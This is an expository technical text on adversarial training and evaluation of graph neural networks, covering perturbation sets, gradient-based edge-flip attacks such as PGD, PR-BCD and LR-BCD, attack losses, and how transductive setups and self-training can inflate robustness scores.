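Two sets differ in kind if neither contains the other, even when they overlap. Under the half-degree rule, the attacker may add edge 2–4, remove edge 2–3, or remove edge 3–4. B_train contains only one of the three resulting graphs, but it also contains five altered graphs that the half-degree rule forbids.

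The names of two attacks don't always show how their threat models are related. PR-BCD and LR-BCD are different algorithms, but at the same global budget PR-BCD can produce every graph that LR-BCD can. Training with LR-BCD and testing with PR-BCD therefore allows a wider set of graphs in testing than in training, and the reverse allows a narrower one. For continuous features, a ball with p = 2 lies inside the ball with p = ∞ if both have radius δ. If the p = 2 radius grows to 3δ and there are 100 features, neither ball contains the other, because the p = 2 attacker can move one feature by 3δ, while the p = ∞ attacker can move all 100 by δ, a Euclidean distance of 10δ.

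### When one set contains another

For a model f, write its worst-case loss on a set B as

$$L_{\mathcal B}(f)=\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B}\ \sum_i \ell\big(f(\tilde G)_i,y_i\big).$$

If B₁ ⊆ B₂, then L_B₁(f) ≤ L_B₂(f). To prove this, let G* be a graph in B₁ on which the loss of f is highest. Such a graph exists because there are finitely many edge changes. G* is also in B₂, so the highest loss on B₂ is at least L_B₁(f). The argument works for any loss, including the number of errors, so robust accuracy on the larger set can't exceed robust accuracy on the smaller set. If B₁ contains only the unaltered graph, then clean loss never exceeds worst-case loss, which Gosch and colleagues use in one of their proofs.

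The inequality holds for true worst cases, but measured scores can violate it. In one experiment by Gosch and colleagues, on synthetic graphs whose edges mostly join nodes of different classes, a GCN's accuracy at ε = 25% was 45.1% under LR-BCD and 47.1% under PR-BCD. Clean accuracy was 62.0% in both cases, which suggests that the models were the same. If so, PR-BCD could make every change that LR-BCD could and still did less damage, so its search must have missed some harmful graphs. Anyone who tests on nested sets can check the attack for such reversals without extra runs.

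Monotonicity compares a single model's results on two sets, so it can't be used to rank different models on the same set. In particular, it doesn't imply that training on a larger set produces the best model for a smaller one. Three invented models illustrate this.

| Model | Error on the clean graph | Worst error on the small set | Worst error on the large set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 30% | 60% |
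| B | 17% | 22% | 45% |
| C | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Each row satisfies the inequality. Ordinary training selects A, training on the small set selects B, and training on the large set selects C. On the large set, B's error is 20 points higher than C's. C's guarantee carries over to the small set, so its error there can't exceed 25%, but that error is still 3 points higher than B's.

C could be a model that ignores edges and classifies each node only by its own features. Gosch and colleagues saw something close to this on Karate Club, a small friendship network. GPRGNN trained under a global budget alone learned to ignore the graph almost entirely. When trained with local budgets as well, it remained robust and still used the edges.

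Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, measured the same pattern on images. They trained separate models with pixel budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255 and tested each one at all five. On CIFAR-10, the model trained at 1/255 classified 86.8% of images correctly at 1/255 but only 20.5% at 8/255. The model trained at 8/255 scored 80.3% at 1/255 and 43.1% at 8/255. Its accuracy on unattacked images was 84.1%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training.

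### The argument for matching

Adversarial training on B is meant to minimise L_B, and a matched test, which also uses B, measures L_B. If training finds parameters θ* that minimise L_B exactly, then L_B(f_θ*) ≤ L_B(f_θ) for every other θ. No model of the same architecture can then do better on B, whether it had ordinary training or was trained on another set. If one does, the training did not fully minimise L_B.

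A poor score on a mismatched test is harder to interpret, because the model may be poorly trained or may simply be facing an attack it never trained for. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, separate the two. In the notation used here, with L for the expected loss on new data and L̂ for the average loss on the training data,

$$L_{\text{eval}}(f)-\hat L_{\text{train}}(f)=\underbrace{L_{\text{eval}}(f)-L_{\text{train}}(f)}_{\text{change of set}}+\underbrace{L_{\text{train}}(f)-\hat L_{\text{train}}(f)}_{\text{change of data}} .$$

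The subscripts name the perturbation set. Suppose that two models both have 45% error on the large set after training on the small one. On the small set, the first has 18% error on the training data and 22% on new data, so the change of set adds 23 points. The second has 41% and 43%, so the change of set adds only 2. The first model would probably gain from training on a larger set, and the second needs better training on the set it already has. Someone who sees only the 45% can't tell which is which, but adding the matched score makes it clear. (The decomposition assumes independent examples. The nodes of one graph are linked, so on graphs the second term also includes whatever changes when new nodes and edges join.)

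On a narrower test the change of set is zero or negative, so the score may look good even if the training was mediocre.

### Where the argument weakens

In practice the minimisation is only approximate, so a model trained against a different attack can beat the one trained against the test attack. In Hou and Liu's image experiments, which covered three datasets, two architectures and five budgets, the model trained at the test budget was best in 24 of 30 comparisons. In the other six, the model trained at the next larger budget won by between 0.2 and 1.6 points, so matching was never far from the best choice over this range of budgets.

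The training objective also differs from the tested quantity in its data and its loss. Training uses the labelled training nodes and the test uses others, so a model can fit the training nodes better while doing worse on the test nodes. Training also minimises a smooth function of the model's scores, whereas the test counts errors. Gosch and colleagues combine adversarial training with self-training, so for most training nodes the target is a label predicted by an earlier model. An ordinary GCN classified 72.0% of the test nodes correctly on Citeseer. If the earlier model does about as well on the unlabelled training nodes, more than a quarter of those predicted labels are wrong, and training would push the model to match them even if it minimised the loss perfectly.

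A more practical objection is that developers don't know which set a real attacker will use. *Learning to Verify* (2026), which is about detecting attacked inputs, warns that adversarial training may protect less when the attack changes, and that results from one perturbation model therefore support only limited conclusions. In the three-model example, suppose the attacker stays within the small set with probability p and otherwise uses the large one. The expected error of B is 22p + 45(1 − p), and that of C is 25. B is the better choice only if p exceeds 87%, so even a perfect matched score for B wouldn't justify deploying it unless the developer were very sure the attacker would stay within the small set.

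Hou and Liu handle uncertainty about the attack budget by giving the network the budget as an extra input, so that one model can behave like several. They report good results even when the stated budget is wrong, but someone still has to supply an estimate. Training on randomly drawn budgets needs no estimate, but it trades some robustness for clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, compared with training at 8/255, it raised clean accuracy from 84.1% to 87.6% and lowered accuracy under the 8/255 attack from 43.1% to 39.2%.

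Matching also allows a developer to choose an easy set. If the set for A is the clean graph alone, A, B and C have matched errors of 15%, 22% and 25%, so ranking them by matched score would put A, the least protected model, first. Matched scores are comparable only when the sets are the same, so the developer has to fix the set before training, and every method in the comparison has to use it. Under those conditions, matching is a good way to find out whether a training method works, but it can't establish that the set was the right one.

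### Testing on attacks that nobody trained for

If the attacker's set is uncertain, it makes sense to test on sets not used in training. Researchers on image recognition have done this for years. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) argued in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that attackers adapt and won't restrict themselves to small pixel changes. They built ImageNet-UA, a collection of tests that included adversarial versions of fog and snow. Four of the attacks in the collection were new. They found that the defences of the time provided little robustness to attacks outside their training.

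Researchers then used "unforeseen" in different senses. Some applied it to any attack absent from training, even a weaker one. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal reserve the word for cases where the set of test attacks strictly contains the set of training attacks, and call the attacker foreseen if the test set is equal or narrower. They note that Laidlaw and colleagues (2021) trained a model with an attack based on perceived image similarity and found it robust to several other kinds of attack. But the training attack was stronger than all of those and covered a large portion of them, so much of the apparent generalisation was to a narrower test. The definition from Dai and colleagues doesn't cover sets that are different in kind. It could include them by comparing B_train with the union of the two sets.

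They also prove a condition under which robustness carries over. Split the model into a part h that computes features and a final classifier g, and define the variation of h on a set as the largest distance between the features of two permitted versions of an input, averaged over inputs. Then

$$L_{\text{eval}}(f)-L_{\text{train}}(f)\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,\mathcal B_{\text{eval}}),$$

where V is the variation, σ limits how fast the output of g can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the output. The proof is short. The original input belongs to B_train, so L_train is at least the clean loss, and the loss can rise above its clean value only as far as the features can move. The difficulty is that computing V requires B_eval, which the developer doesn't have. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal therefore assume that variation on the training set limits variation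 on the test set in some known way, and penalise the former during training. This improved accuracy on several unforeseen image attacks. For a graph network, though, small variation under one added edge may say little about variation under ten, and the assumption would need checking for the particular sets.

Later work tests models on a wider range of perturbations. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains against small changes to every pixel and tests on 23 types of perturbation, some adversarial and some ordinary, such as noise. It cautions that robustness to ordinary synthetic perturbations has correlated only weakly with robustness to natural changes in the data, at least for models trained from scratch. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) distinguishes defences against several attacks known in advance from defences against unknown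 ones, and pursues a third approach, retraining the model as new kinds of attack appear.

The same design can be used for graphs, although none of these figures carry over, and graphs have no equivalent of fog. A developer who trains on edge flips could test on added nodes or altered features, and one who trains with local budgets could test without them. Such results are most useful next to a matched score, which shows how much of a failure comes from the new set of attacks. The developer also needs to check that altering the graphs doesn't change the correct labels.

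### Choosing a checkpoint

Training produces a new model after each update, and the developer has to choose which one to keep. Choosing by performance under attack requires a perturbation set, just as training and testing do. Gosch and colleagues train for up to 3,000 epochs, or training steps. The first ten epochs use the clean graph. After each later epoch, they attack the validation nodes with the training attack and measure the loss. They keep the model with the lowest loss and stop once 200 epochs pass without an improvement. The choice of model therefore depends on B_train and on the same 20-step search used in training.

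Now suppose that A, B and C are three checkpoints from a single training run on the large set. Selecting by clean accuracy keeps A, whose worst error on the large set is 60%, and discards C, whose worst error is 25%. Two papers could therefore use the same inner attack and report very different robustness because they select checkpoints differently.

If the developer selects a checkpoint using the test set's attack instead of the training set's, they will keep the one that happens to do best against the test attack. This is reasonable if they expect that attack, but it can no longer count as unforeseen. The same applies if they use the test attack to tune the learning rate or model size. To claim that a model generalises to new attacks, the developer has to keep those attacks out of every decision made before the test.

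### A set defined by a generator

For some methods, B_train is difficult to identify. *AdvSynGNN* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trains a graph classifier together with a generator, a small network that takes the features of two nodes and outputs a probability P_ij of flipping the edge between them. The altered adjacency matrix follows the usual formula for edge flips, Ã = A + (J − 2A) ⊙ P, but P holds probabilities instead of zeros and ones. With P_ij = 0.2, an existing edge gets a weight of 0.8 and an absent one a weight of 0.2. A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish altered graphs from real ones, and the generator learns to produce graphs that the discriminator classifies as real.

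Fu and colleagues state the objective as a worst case over the support of the generator's distribution, which means every perturbation with a nonzero probability. But P_ij is the output of a sigmoid, which never reaches exactly 0 or 1. If pairs flip independently, every combination of flips among the candidate pairs is therefore possible, and B_train contains all of them no matter what the generator has learned. The theory separately assumes a maximum perturbation size, but the formula contains no budget. The listed training steps use only the single weighted graph that the formula gives, without searching the set for the worst one. If B_train is defined by those steps instead, it contains one graph at a time, which changes whenever the generator does.

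The reported diagnostics raise a further problem. The paper gives an average entropy of 0.69 to 0.73 nats for the generator's flip probabilities as evidence that its perturbations vary. Entropy here measures how uncertain each flip is, and for a yes-or-no event it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. The upper figure is therefore impossible under the paper's own formula. The lower figure implies that the probabilities are typically between about 0.46 and 0.54. At exactly 0.5, a candidate pair gets a weight of 0.5 whether or not the edge exists, so the altered graph retains no information about the original edges among those pairs. If the lower figure is right, the classifier trained on something close to the removal of the graph rather than on a targeted attack.

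The robustness test uses a different kind of change. Fu and colleagues randomly add or delete edges in OGBN-Proteins, a network of 132,000 proteins, and report the relative fall in ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks correct labels above incorrect ones. Deleting 5% of the edges and adding 5% lowered AdvSynGNN's score by 2.05%, compared with 7.95% for a GCN and 5.12% for the best of the other models. Removing the generator made the result about two points worse. This is fair evidence that the whole system tolerates random noise and that the generator helps.

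It isn't evidence of robustness to an attacker, because the paper includes no optimised attack. Random changes of this size fall within the broad reading of B_train, but by monotonicity the damage they do is only a lower bound on the worst case. The 2018 deletion experiments on Cora by Dai, Li and colleagues showed that the worst case can be much greater. A matched test on AdvSynGNN would require freezing the generator, listing its candidate pairs, setting a budget, and then searching the permitted flips for those that most harm the finished classifier.

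## How training and test attacks search the permitted changes

The perturbation set is usually too large to search in full, so most attacks follow the gradient of the model's loss. The experiments discussed here mainly use three such attacks: PGD, PR-BCD and LR-BCD. PR-BCD is a version of PGD that needs far less memory, and LR-BCD adds local budgets to PR-BCD. How close these attacks come to finding the worst permitted graph depends on settings that usually differ between training and testing.

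### PGD

PGD, or projected gradient descent, is the attack that Xu and colleagues used in their adversarial training. Each possible flip has a value p between 0 and 1, which gives an absent edge a weight of p and an existing edge a weight of 1 − p. Since a GCN can process weighted edges, the loss L becomes a smooth function of all these values, and its gradient shows how fast the loss would rise with each one. The attack repeats

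$$p\;\leftarrow\;\Pi_\Delta\big(p+\alpha\,\nabla L(p)\big),$$

where α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The gradient step raises the values of the most harmful flips and will often exceed the budget. The projection Π_Δ then moves to the nearest point that respects it, meaning the closest set of values that lie between 0 and 1 and sum to at most Δ. Xu and colleagues prove that this only requires subtracting one number λ from every value and clipping the results:

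$$\Pi_\Delta(s)_{ij}=\min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ s_{ij}-\lambda)\big).$$

If the clipped values fit the budget, λ is 0. Otherwise λ is the number that reduces their sum to Δ. The attacker finds it by bisection, halving an interval that contains λ until the interval is small enough.

Suppose a graph has five nodes, a to e, and a gradient step leaves four candidate flips with values ab 0.9, ac 0.8, de 0.6 and ad 0.5. The global budget is 2. The values sum to 2.8, which is 0.8 over the budget, so λ is 0.2 and the projected values are 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3.

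After the last step, the attacker has to turn these values into actual flips. Xu and colleagues use them as probabilities, draw several random graphs, and keep the most harmful one that respects the budget. In the example, 30% of draws exceed the budget of two flips, another 30% leave part of it unused, and 18% contain exactly ab and ac. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) replace the first of 20 draws with the Δ flips that have the largest values, here ab and ac. This guarantees at least one valid graph and usually makes the attack stronger.

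### Random blocks, and the memory they save

PGD needs a value and a gradient for every pair of nodes, including pairs without an edge. The arXiv graph has 170,000 papers, which make 14.3 billion pairs. Geisler and colleagues put its full adjacency matrix at 115 GB with four bytes per entry. A list of only the existing edges in arXiv takes 23 MB. An attack needs several times as much memory as the matrix. On PubMed, a smaller citation graph, the matrix takes 1.56 GB and the attack about 20 GB. At the same ratio, an attack on arXiv would need about 1.5 TB.

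PR-BCD, or projected randomized block coordinate descent, avoids the full matrix by working on a random block of b pairs. Each step has three parts:

1. The attacker computes the gradient for the pairs in the block and updates their values.
2. The attacker projects the values onto the global budget, exactly as in PGD.
3. The attacker keeps the promising pairs and replaces the rest with new random ones. The pairs to replace are those whose value is zero or, if these make up less than half of the block, the half with the lowest values.

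After a set number of steps, the attacker stops drawing new pairs and refines the values of those that remain. PGD is the special case in which the block contains every pair. Geisler and colleagues describe a storage format that takes 20 bytes per edge, so a block of three million pairs occupies 60 MB. The graph neural network then takes up most of the memory.

A random block of three million pairs holds only 0.02% of the pairs in arXiv, but the attacker rarely needs one particular false edge. For any given paper, the block contains about 35 of its possible partners. If one in ten possible partners would do enough harm, the chance that the block contains none of them is only about 2.5%.

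The experiments mostly support this. On small graphs, Geisler and colleagues found that the block size hardly mattered over a wide range. With a budget of 10% of the edges in Cora-ML, PGD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 66.2%, and PR-BCD lowered it to 64.5%. On larger graphs the block size mattered more, though more steps could make the attack stronger. A greedy variant, GR-BCD, immediately flips the pairs with the largest gradients in each block and rarely reverses a flip. It lowered the same GCN's accuracy to 62.2%, so PR-BCD had not found the most damaging graph the budget permitted.

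(The method isn't limited to evasion: *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) uses PR-BCD for poisoning attacks on larger graphs.)

### Local budgets as a knapsack problem

With local budgets, subtracting a single λ no longer works. Every flip counts towards the limits of two nodes, so a correction at one node affects others. Finding the nearest permitted point is then a notoriously hard problem, as Gosch and colleagues note. Their attack, LR-BCD, replaces it with a knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable selection of items without exceeding a weight limit. The items are candidate flips, and there is one limit for the whole graph and another for each node. Let s_ij be the value of a flip after the gradient step and ŝ_ij the same value clipped to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker chooses the fraction c_ij of each flip to keep:

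$$\max_{c}\ \sum_{i<j}s_{ij}c_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i<j}\hat s_{ij}c_{ij}\le\Delta,\qquad \sum_j \hat s_{ij}c_{ij}\le\Delta^{(l)}_i\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad 0\le c_{ij}\le 1 .$$

The projected value of a flip is ŝ_ij c_ij. LR-BCD solves the problem approximately by going through the flips from largest to smallest value and accepting each one that fits within the remaining global budget and the remaining local budgets of both nodes.

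| Candidate flip | After the gradient step | Subtracting λ (PGD, PR-BCD) | Greedy, global budget only | Greedy, local budget of 1 per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| ac | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| de | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| ad | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Final flips | | ab, ac (largest values) | ab, ac | ab, de |

Without local budgets, ab and ac use 1.7 of the global budget and de no longer fits. If every node has a local budget of 1, accepting ab leaves node a with 0.1, which rules out both ac and ad, but de still fits because it involves neither a nor b. (The table follows the published pseudocode, which skips a flip that doesn't fit. The main text of the paper instead gives such a flip part of the remaining budget.) To produce the final graph, the attacker repeats the procedure with each flip counting as 1, which yields ab and de. The budgets are whole numbers,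 so the result is always a proper graph and the attacker doesn't need random draws.

LR-BCD favours the largest values because its greedy order takes them first. When values lie between 0 and 1, each flip's worth equals its weight, so every way of filling the global budget gives the same total, and the formula does not rank ab above ad.

This procedure can miss the best combination. Suppose the candidates are ab (0.9), ac (0.8) and bd (0.8), with the same budgets. The greedy attacker takes ab, which rules out the other two, although ac and bd together are worth 1.6. In the final selection, the greedy total is at least half the best possible total, because each accepted flip rules out at most two flips of the best selection, neither of which has a higher value.

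Gosch and colleagues tested LR-BCD's greedy projection on Cora-ML by removing the local budgets, so that LR-BCD searched the same set of graphs as PR-BCD. The two attacks then performed similarly. When the local budgets were restored, LR-BCD did less damage. This suggests that LR-BCD is weaker mainly because it has fewer graphs to choose from, not because it searches them badly. The experiment can't show how much damage the greedy projection misses when local budgets apply, because PR-BCD can't respect those budgets and so can't serve as a comparison.

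### What the attack tries to raise

The tester wants to know how far accuracy can fall, but accuracy changes in jumps and gives the attacker no useful gradient. The attacker instead increases a smooth substitute loss, and the choice of loss considerably affects the attack's strength.

A common choice is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is now the probability the model gives the correct class. It grows without limit as p approaches 0, so an attacker can keep raising it by making wrong predictions more wrong. When Geisler and colleagues attacked a single-layer GCN with a budget of 1% of the edges, the cross-entropy rose throughout the attack. In some of these runs, accuracy fell and then recovered almost to its level before the attack.

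A two-class example shows the problem. Let m be the margin, the model's score for the correct class minus its score for the other class. The prediction is correct if m is positive, and the model gives the correct class probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The table shows how fast each loss rises as m falls, for three nodes with different levels of model confidence. The faster a node's loss rises, the more weight the gradient gives to flips that affect that node.

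| Attack loss | Formula | Already wrong (p = 0.01) | Barely right (p = 0.55) | Safely right (p = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Margin | −m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | min(−m, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | cross-entropy, correctly classified nodes only | 0 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| tanh margin | −tanh m | 0.0004 | 0.96 | 0.0004 |

Cross-entropy gives the node that is already misclassified more than twice as much weight as the node that is barely classified correctly, although attacking the misclassified node further can't lower accuracy. The plain margin gives all three nodes equal weight. The Carlini–Wagner loss, which comes from attacks on images, gives no weight to misclassified nodes but weights safe and vulnerable nodes equally. An attack that uses it can therefore use its whole budget on safe nodes without changing any predictions.

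Geisler and colleagues argue that an attacker with a small budget should begin with the correctly classified nodes closest to the decision boundary. They prove this by assuming that the attacked nodes don't influence one another and that a node with a larger margin takes at least as many flips to misclassify. The proof is an exchange argument. If a plan attacks a node with a large margin and leaves out one with a smaller margin, replacing the first with the second takes no more flips and causes just as many errors. The assumptions are simplifications, but on Cora-ML a single flip was enough to misclassify each of the 22.9% of nodes with the smallest margins.

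Masked cross-entropy fits this argument, and it made a greedy attack much stronger. With a 10% budget on Cora-ML, the greedy attack lowered the GCN's accuracy to 73.6% with ordinary cross-entropy and to 64.1% with the masked version. Masking didn't help PGD, which lowered accuracy to 73.6% with it and 72.0% without it, probably because of the projection. Once a node is misclassified, its flips receive no further gradient, but PGD keeps subtracting λ from their values at every step. The flips weaken until the node is classified correctly again, and the cycle repeats.

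The tanh margin avoids this because it is still steep just past the boundary, so the attack pushes each node safely onto the wrong side before moving on. With this loss, PGD lowered accuracy to 66.2%, 5.8 points lower than with cross-entropy for the same model and budget. But cross-entropy did slightly more damage than the tanh margin when Geisler and colleagues transferred these perturbations to a network with their Soft Median defence, which gives less weight to neighbours with unusual features.

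Xu and colleagues used cross-entropy for adversarial training. Gosch and colleagues used the tanh margin loss for the inner attack, for updating the model and for the test attack, so the loss does not differ between training and testing in their experiments.

### Twenty steps in training, five hundred in testing

The test attacks run for more steps than the training attack. In training, the inner attack runs for 20 steps and uses the result of the last one. In testing, PR-BCD runs for 400 steps, returns to the best one, and refines its values for another 100 steps without drawing new node pairs. LR-BCD and PGD run for 400 steps.

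The reason is the amount of computation that training requires. Geisler and colleagues had suggested that their attacks would suit adversarial training but left this for later because of the overhead. A test needs one attack, whereas training needs two in almost every epoch, one on the training nodes and one on the validation nodes. At 20 steps per attack, 3,000 epochs require nearly 120,000 attack steps.

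On arXiv, Gosch and colleagues report that adversarial training with LR-BCD took about 10 seconds per epoch and less than 20 GB of memory, whereas training with PGD would have needed several terabytes. The full 3,000 epochs would take a little over eight hours. If the inner attack ran for 500 steps and the time grew in proportion, the same training would take almost nine days. A single strong test is much faster. Geisler and colleagues trained an ordinary model on arXiv for 500 epochs and attacked it with 500 steps of PR-BCD in less than two minutes total. Respecting local budgets adds little time or memory. LR-BCD sorts the block, which takes time proportional to b log b, and its memory grows in proportion to b, as it does for PR-BCD.

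A short search covers much less of the perturbation set. With blocks of three million pairs, 400 steps can examine at most 8% of the pairs in arXiv, and 20 steps at most 0.4%. The 20-step share is somewhat higher in training because the training graph is smaller than the full graph. The values also can't move as far in a short search. In the PGD test attack, the learning rate at step t is 0.1Δ/√t, so the first 20 steps can move them only a fifth as far as 400 steps can.

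Besides leaving part of the set untrained, a weak inner attack can make training prefer the wrong model. Write L₂₀(θ) for the loss that 20 steps reach on a model with parameters θ. It is never larger than the true worst case, L_B(θ). If the shortfall were the same for all parameters, then minimising L₂₀ would also minimise L_B and the weak search would do no harm. But the shortfall depends on the model. Suppose that 20 steps find a 20% error in one model whose true worst case is 35%, and a 22% error in another whose true worst case is 25%. Training would choose the first, which is the less robust of the two. (Some defences produce such a shortfall by spoiling the gradients that the attack follows.)

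Repeating the attack during training partly makes up for this. Each inner attack starts from a new random block, so a later update may find a harmful flip that an earlier one missed by chance, and over thousands of updates the model trains on far more graphs than any single search could reach. Repetition doesn't help with graphs that the search misses systematically. If two flips raise the loss only in combination, the gradient won't lead the attacker to them however often the search restarts. Graphs with both flips belong to B_train, but the model never trains on them. A longer test attack may not find them either, since it follows the same kind of gradient.

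Test attacks with the same name can also search different shares of the same graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked a defended GCN on arXiv using PR-BCD with blocks of one million pairs, for 200 steps and then another 50 with the best block fixed. That search could examine at most 1.4% of the pairs, less than a fifth of the maximum for the test attack above. Comparing two scores under PR-BCD therefore requires knowing the block size, the number of steps and the attack loss as well as the budget.

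### From weighted edges to real ones

All three attacks search among weighted graphs, but the perturbation set contains only unweighted ones. Converting the search result to an unweighted graph can therefore make the attack less damaging.

In the five-paper chain from the start, the model begins to misclassify paper 1 when the weight of the false citation between papers 1 and 5 reaches about 0.63. An attacker with a budget of one flip can therefore cause this error in the weighted graph and have 0.37 left for other pairs. In the real graph, the false citation uses the whole budget, so the attacker loses any changes made with the remaining 0.37. Converting the weighted graph to a real one can also add damage. At a weight of 0.5, the model still classifies paper 1 correctly, but it gets paper 1 wrong if the attacker rounds the weight up to 1.

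The gap tends to be small when nearly all the values have settled close to 0 or 1, and larger when many remain in between. A 20-step attack is more likely to stop while many values are still in between, so the model may train on a weaker attack than the weighted graph the search had reached. This loss adds to whatever the short search missed. Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring the gap.

Gosch and colleagues partly compensate for this in LR-BCD by multiplying the learning rate by 20 during training, so that the values settle sooner. For PGD and PR-BCD, they use the same learning rates in training as in testing. LR-BCD's greedy projection also leaves fewer intermediate values. In the five-node example, two flips keep a positive value, whereas subtracting λ leaves four. Models trained with PR-BCD and LR-BCD may therefore differ both in which set the inner attack searched and in how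 well it searched that set.

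## When the test nodes were already seen in training

A model can do well against a strong attack on the right perturbation set only because the developer trained it on the test nodes. Most graph benchmarks allow this, because the developer trains on the whole graph with most of the labels hidden and the tester counts how many of those labels the model predicts correctly. This is a sensible way to measure clean accuracy, but it can make a defence against evasion attacks look much better than it is.

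### Two learning problems

In transductive learning there is a single graph G with n nodes. The developer knows the labels of the first m nodes and wants to label the other n − m, whose features and edges are already in the training graph. If ℓ₀/₁ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the number of errors is

$$\mathcal L_{0/1}(f)=\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell_{0/1}\big(f(G)_i,\,y_i\big).$$

In inductive learning, new nodes arrive after training. Some process 𝒟 draws a larger graph G′ with labels y′, given the training graph, and the developer wants as few errors as possible on the set I of new nodes, averaged over the graphs that might arrive:

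$$\mathbb E_{(G',y')\sim\mathcal D(G,y)}\ \sum_{i\in I}\ell_{0/1}\big(f(G')_i,\,y'_i\big).$$

Gosch and colleagues note that the same formula covers graphs whose old nodes and edges also change, and graphs that have nothing in common with the training graph. A GCN can be used for both transductive and inductive learning because it applies the same weights to every node, including nodes it has never processed. The two settings differ in their data. Cora, Citeseer and PubMed were designed for transductive learning, whereas arXiv comes with a split by date, so developers can train on older papers and test on newer ones.

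An evasion attack adds a maximization to each formula:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(f)=\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell_{0/1}\big(f(\tilde G)_i,y_i\big),\qquad
\mathcal L^{\text{ind}}_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb E_{(G',y')}\ \max_{\tilde G'\in\mathcal B(G')}\ \sum_{i\in I}\ell_{0/1}\big(f(\tilde G')_i,y'_i\big).$$

The transductive formula, on the left, contains no new data. Nobody adds papers or genuine citations, so the test graph can differ from the training graph only if an attacker has changed it. Gosch and colleagues point out that this is, strictly speaking, already an inductive problem, because the model has to classify nodes in a graph it didn't train on. It is an unusual one because every change is malicious, so a defender could detect any attack by comparing the test graph with a copy of the training graph, and undo it by restoring that copy.

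In the transductive setting, training and testing also match as closely as possible, because B_train and B_eval are both B(G). This can't happen when new nodes join the graph.

### A perfect defence that learns nothing

Take any model f and give it a memory of the clean training graph. Whatever graph arrives at test time, the new model f̃ discards it and classifies the stored one, so f̃(G̃) = f(G) for every G̃. The first proposition by Gosch and colleagues states that

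$$\mathcal L_{0/1}(f)=\mathcal L_{0/1}(\tilde f)=\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f).$$

The proof has two steps:

1. On the clean graph, f̃ and f make the same predictions, so they make the same number of errors.
2. On every altered graph, f̃ still makes those predictions. The number of errors is therefore the same for every graph in B(G), and the maximum equals the clean number.

The size of the budget plays no part in this. The attacker could replace the entire graph without changing a single prediction.

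The second proposition shows that the same trick solves the min-max problem of adversarial training. Suppose that θ* minimises the clean error and that B(G) contains G itself. Then

$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f_{\theta^*})=\min_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f_\theta)\ \le\ \min_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta).$$

1. By the first proposition, the worst-case error of f̃ with parameters θ equals the clean error of f with the same θ. The parameters that minimise one therefore minimise the other, which gives the equality.
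2. Since G belongs to B(G), the clean error of any model is at most its worst-case error.
3. The clean error at θ* is at most the clean error at any other θ, and so at most the worst-case error at any θ. This includes the θ that does best under attack, which gives the inequality.

Ordinary training plus a stored copy is therefore at least as good as the best possible adversarial training of the same architecture. The second proposition assumes that the developer can minimise errors on nodes whose labels are hidden, which nobody can do exactly. The first holds without this assumption for whatever model the developer has. In the 2019 experiment by Xu and colleagues, an adversarially trained GCN had 78.0% accuracy on Cora under attack. Storing the ordinary GCN's predictions would have kept its clean accuracy of 81.8%.

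### Why new nodes block the trick

Suppose a sixth paper joins the five-paper chain after training and contains "neuron" once and "gene" once. It is either a neuroscience paper linked to paper 2 or a genetics paper linked to paper 5. The original model classifies it correctly in both cases. It gives scores of 1.21 for neuroscience and 0.50 for genetics in the first case, and 0.50 for neuroscience and 1.72 for genetics in the second.

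An attacker with a budget of one flip now adds the other link. Both cases then produce the same graph, in which paper 6 is linked to papers 2 and 5. The model scores paper 6 at 0.91 for neuroscience and 1.33 for genetics, so it predicts genetics, which is right in the second case and wrong in the first. No model can be right in both cases, because a model makes one prediction for one graph. If the two cases are equally likely, every model has an expected error of at least 50% on paper 6 under this attack, even if it makes no errors without the attack. A stored copy of the chain doesn't help, because the chain doesn't include paper 6.

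The expectation in the inductive formula covers different clean graphs. Several of them can lead to the same altered graph, and the model must then give the same answer for all of them. The transductive problem has only one clean graph, so the right answers are the same for every graph in the set.

Memorizing the training graph still helps somewhat if the graph only gains new nodes. A model could restore all the links between old nodes, so an attacker could only alter the links of new ones. But if links between old nodes can also change for legitimate reasons, restoring them would undo those changes along with the attacker's.

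### How self-training leaks the clean graph

A common training method can unintentionally produce nearly the same result as stored copies. This is the more serious problem, because a tester could forbid stored copies.

The method is self-training. The developer first trains a model with parameters θ′ on the labelled nodes and uses it to predict labels for all the unlabelled ones. These predictions are called pseudo-labels. The developer then trains a second model from scratch on every node, with true labels where they exist and pseudo-labels elsewhere. Combined with adversarial training, the objective becomes

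$$\min_\theta\max_{\tilde G\in\mathcal B(G)}\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,y_i\big)+\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde G)_i,\,f_{\theta'}(G)_i\big)\Big\}.$$

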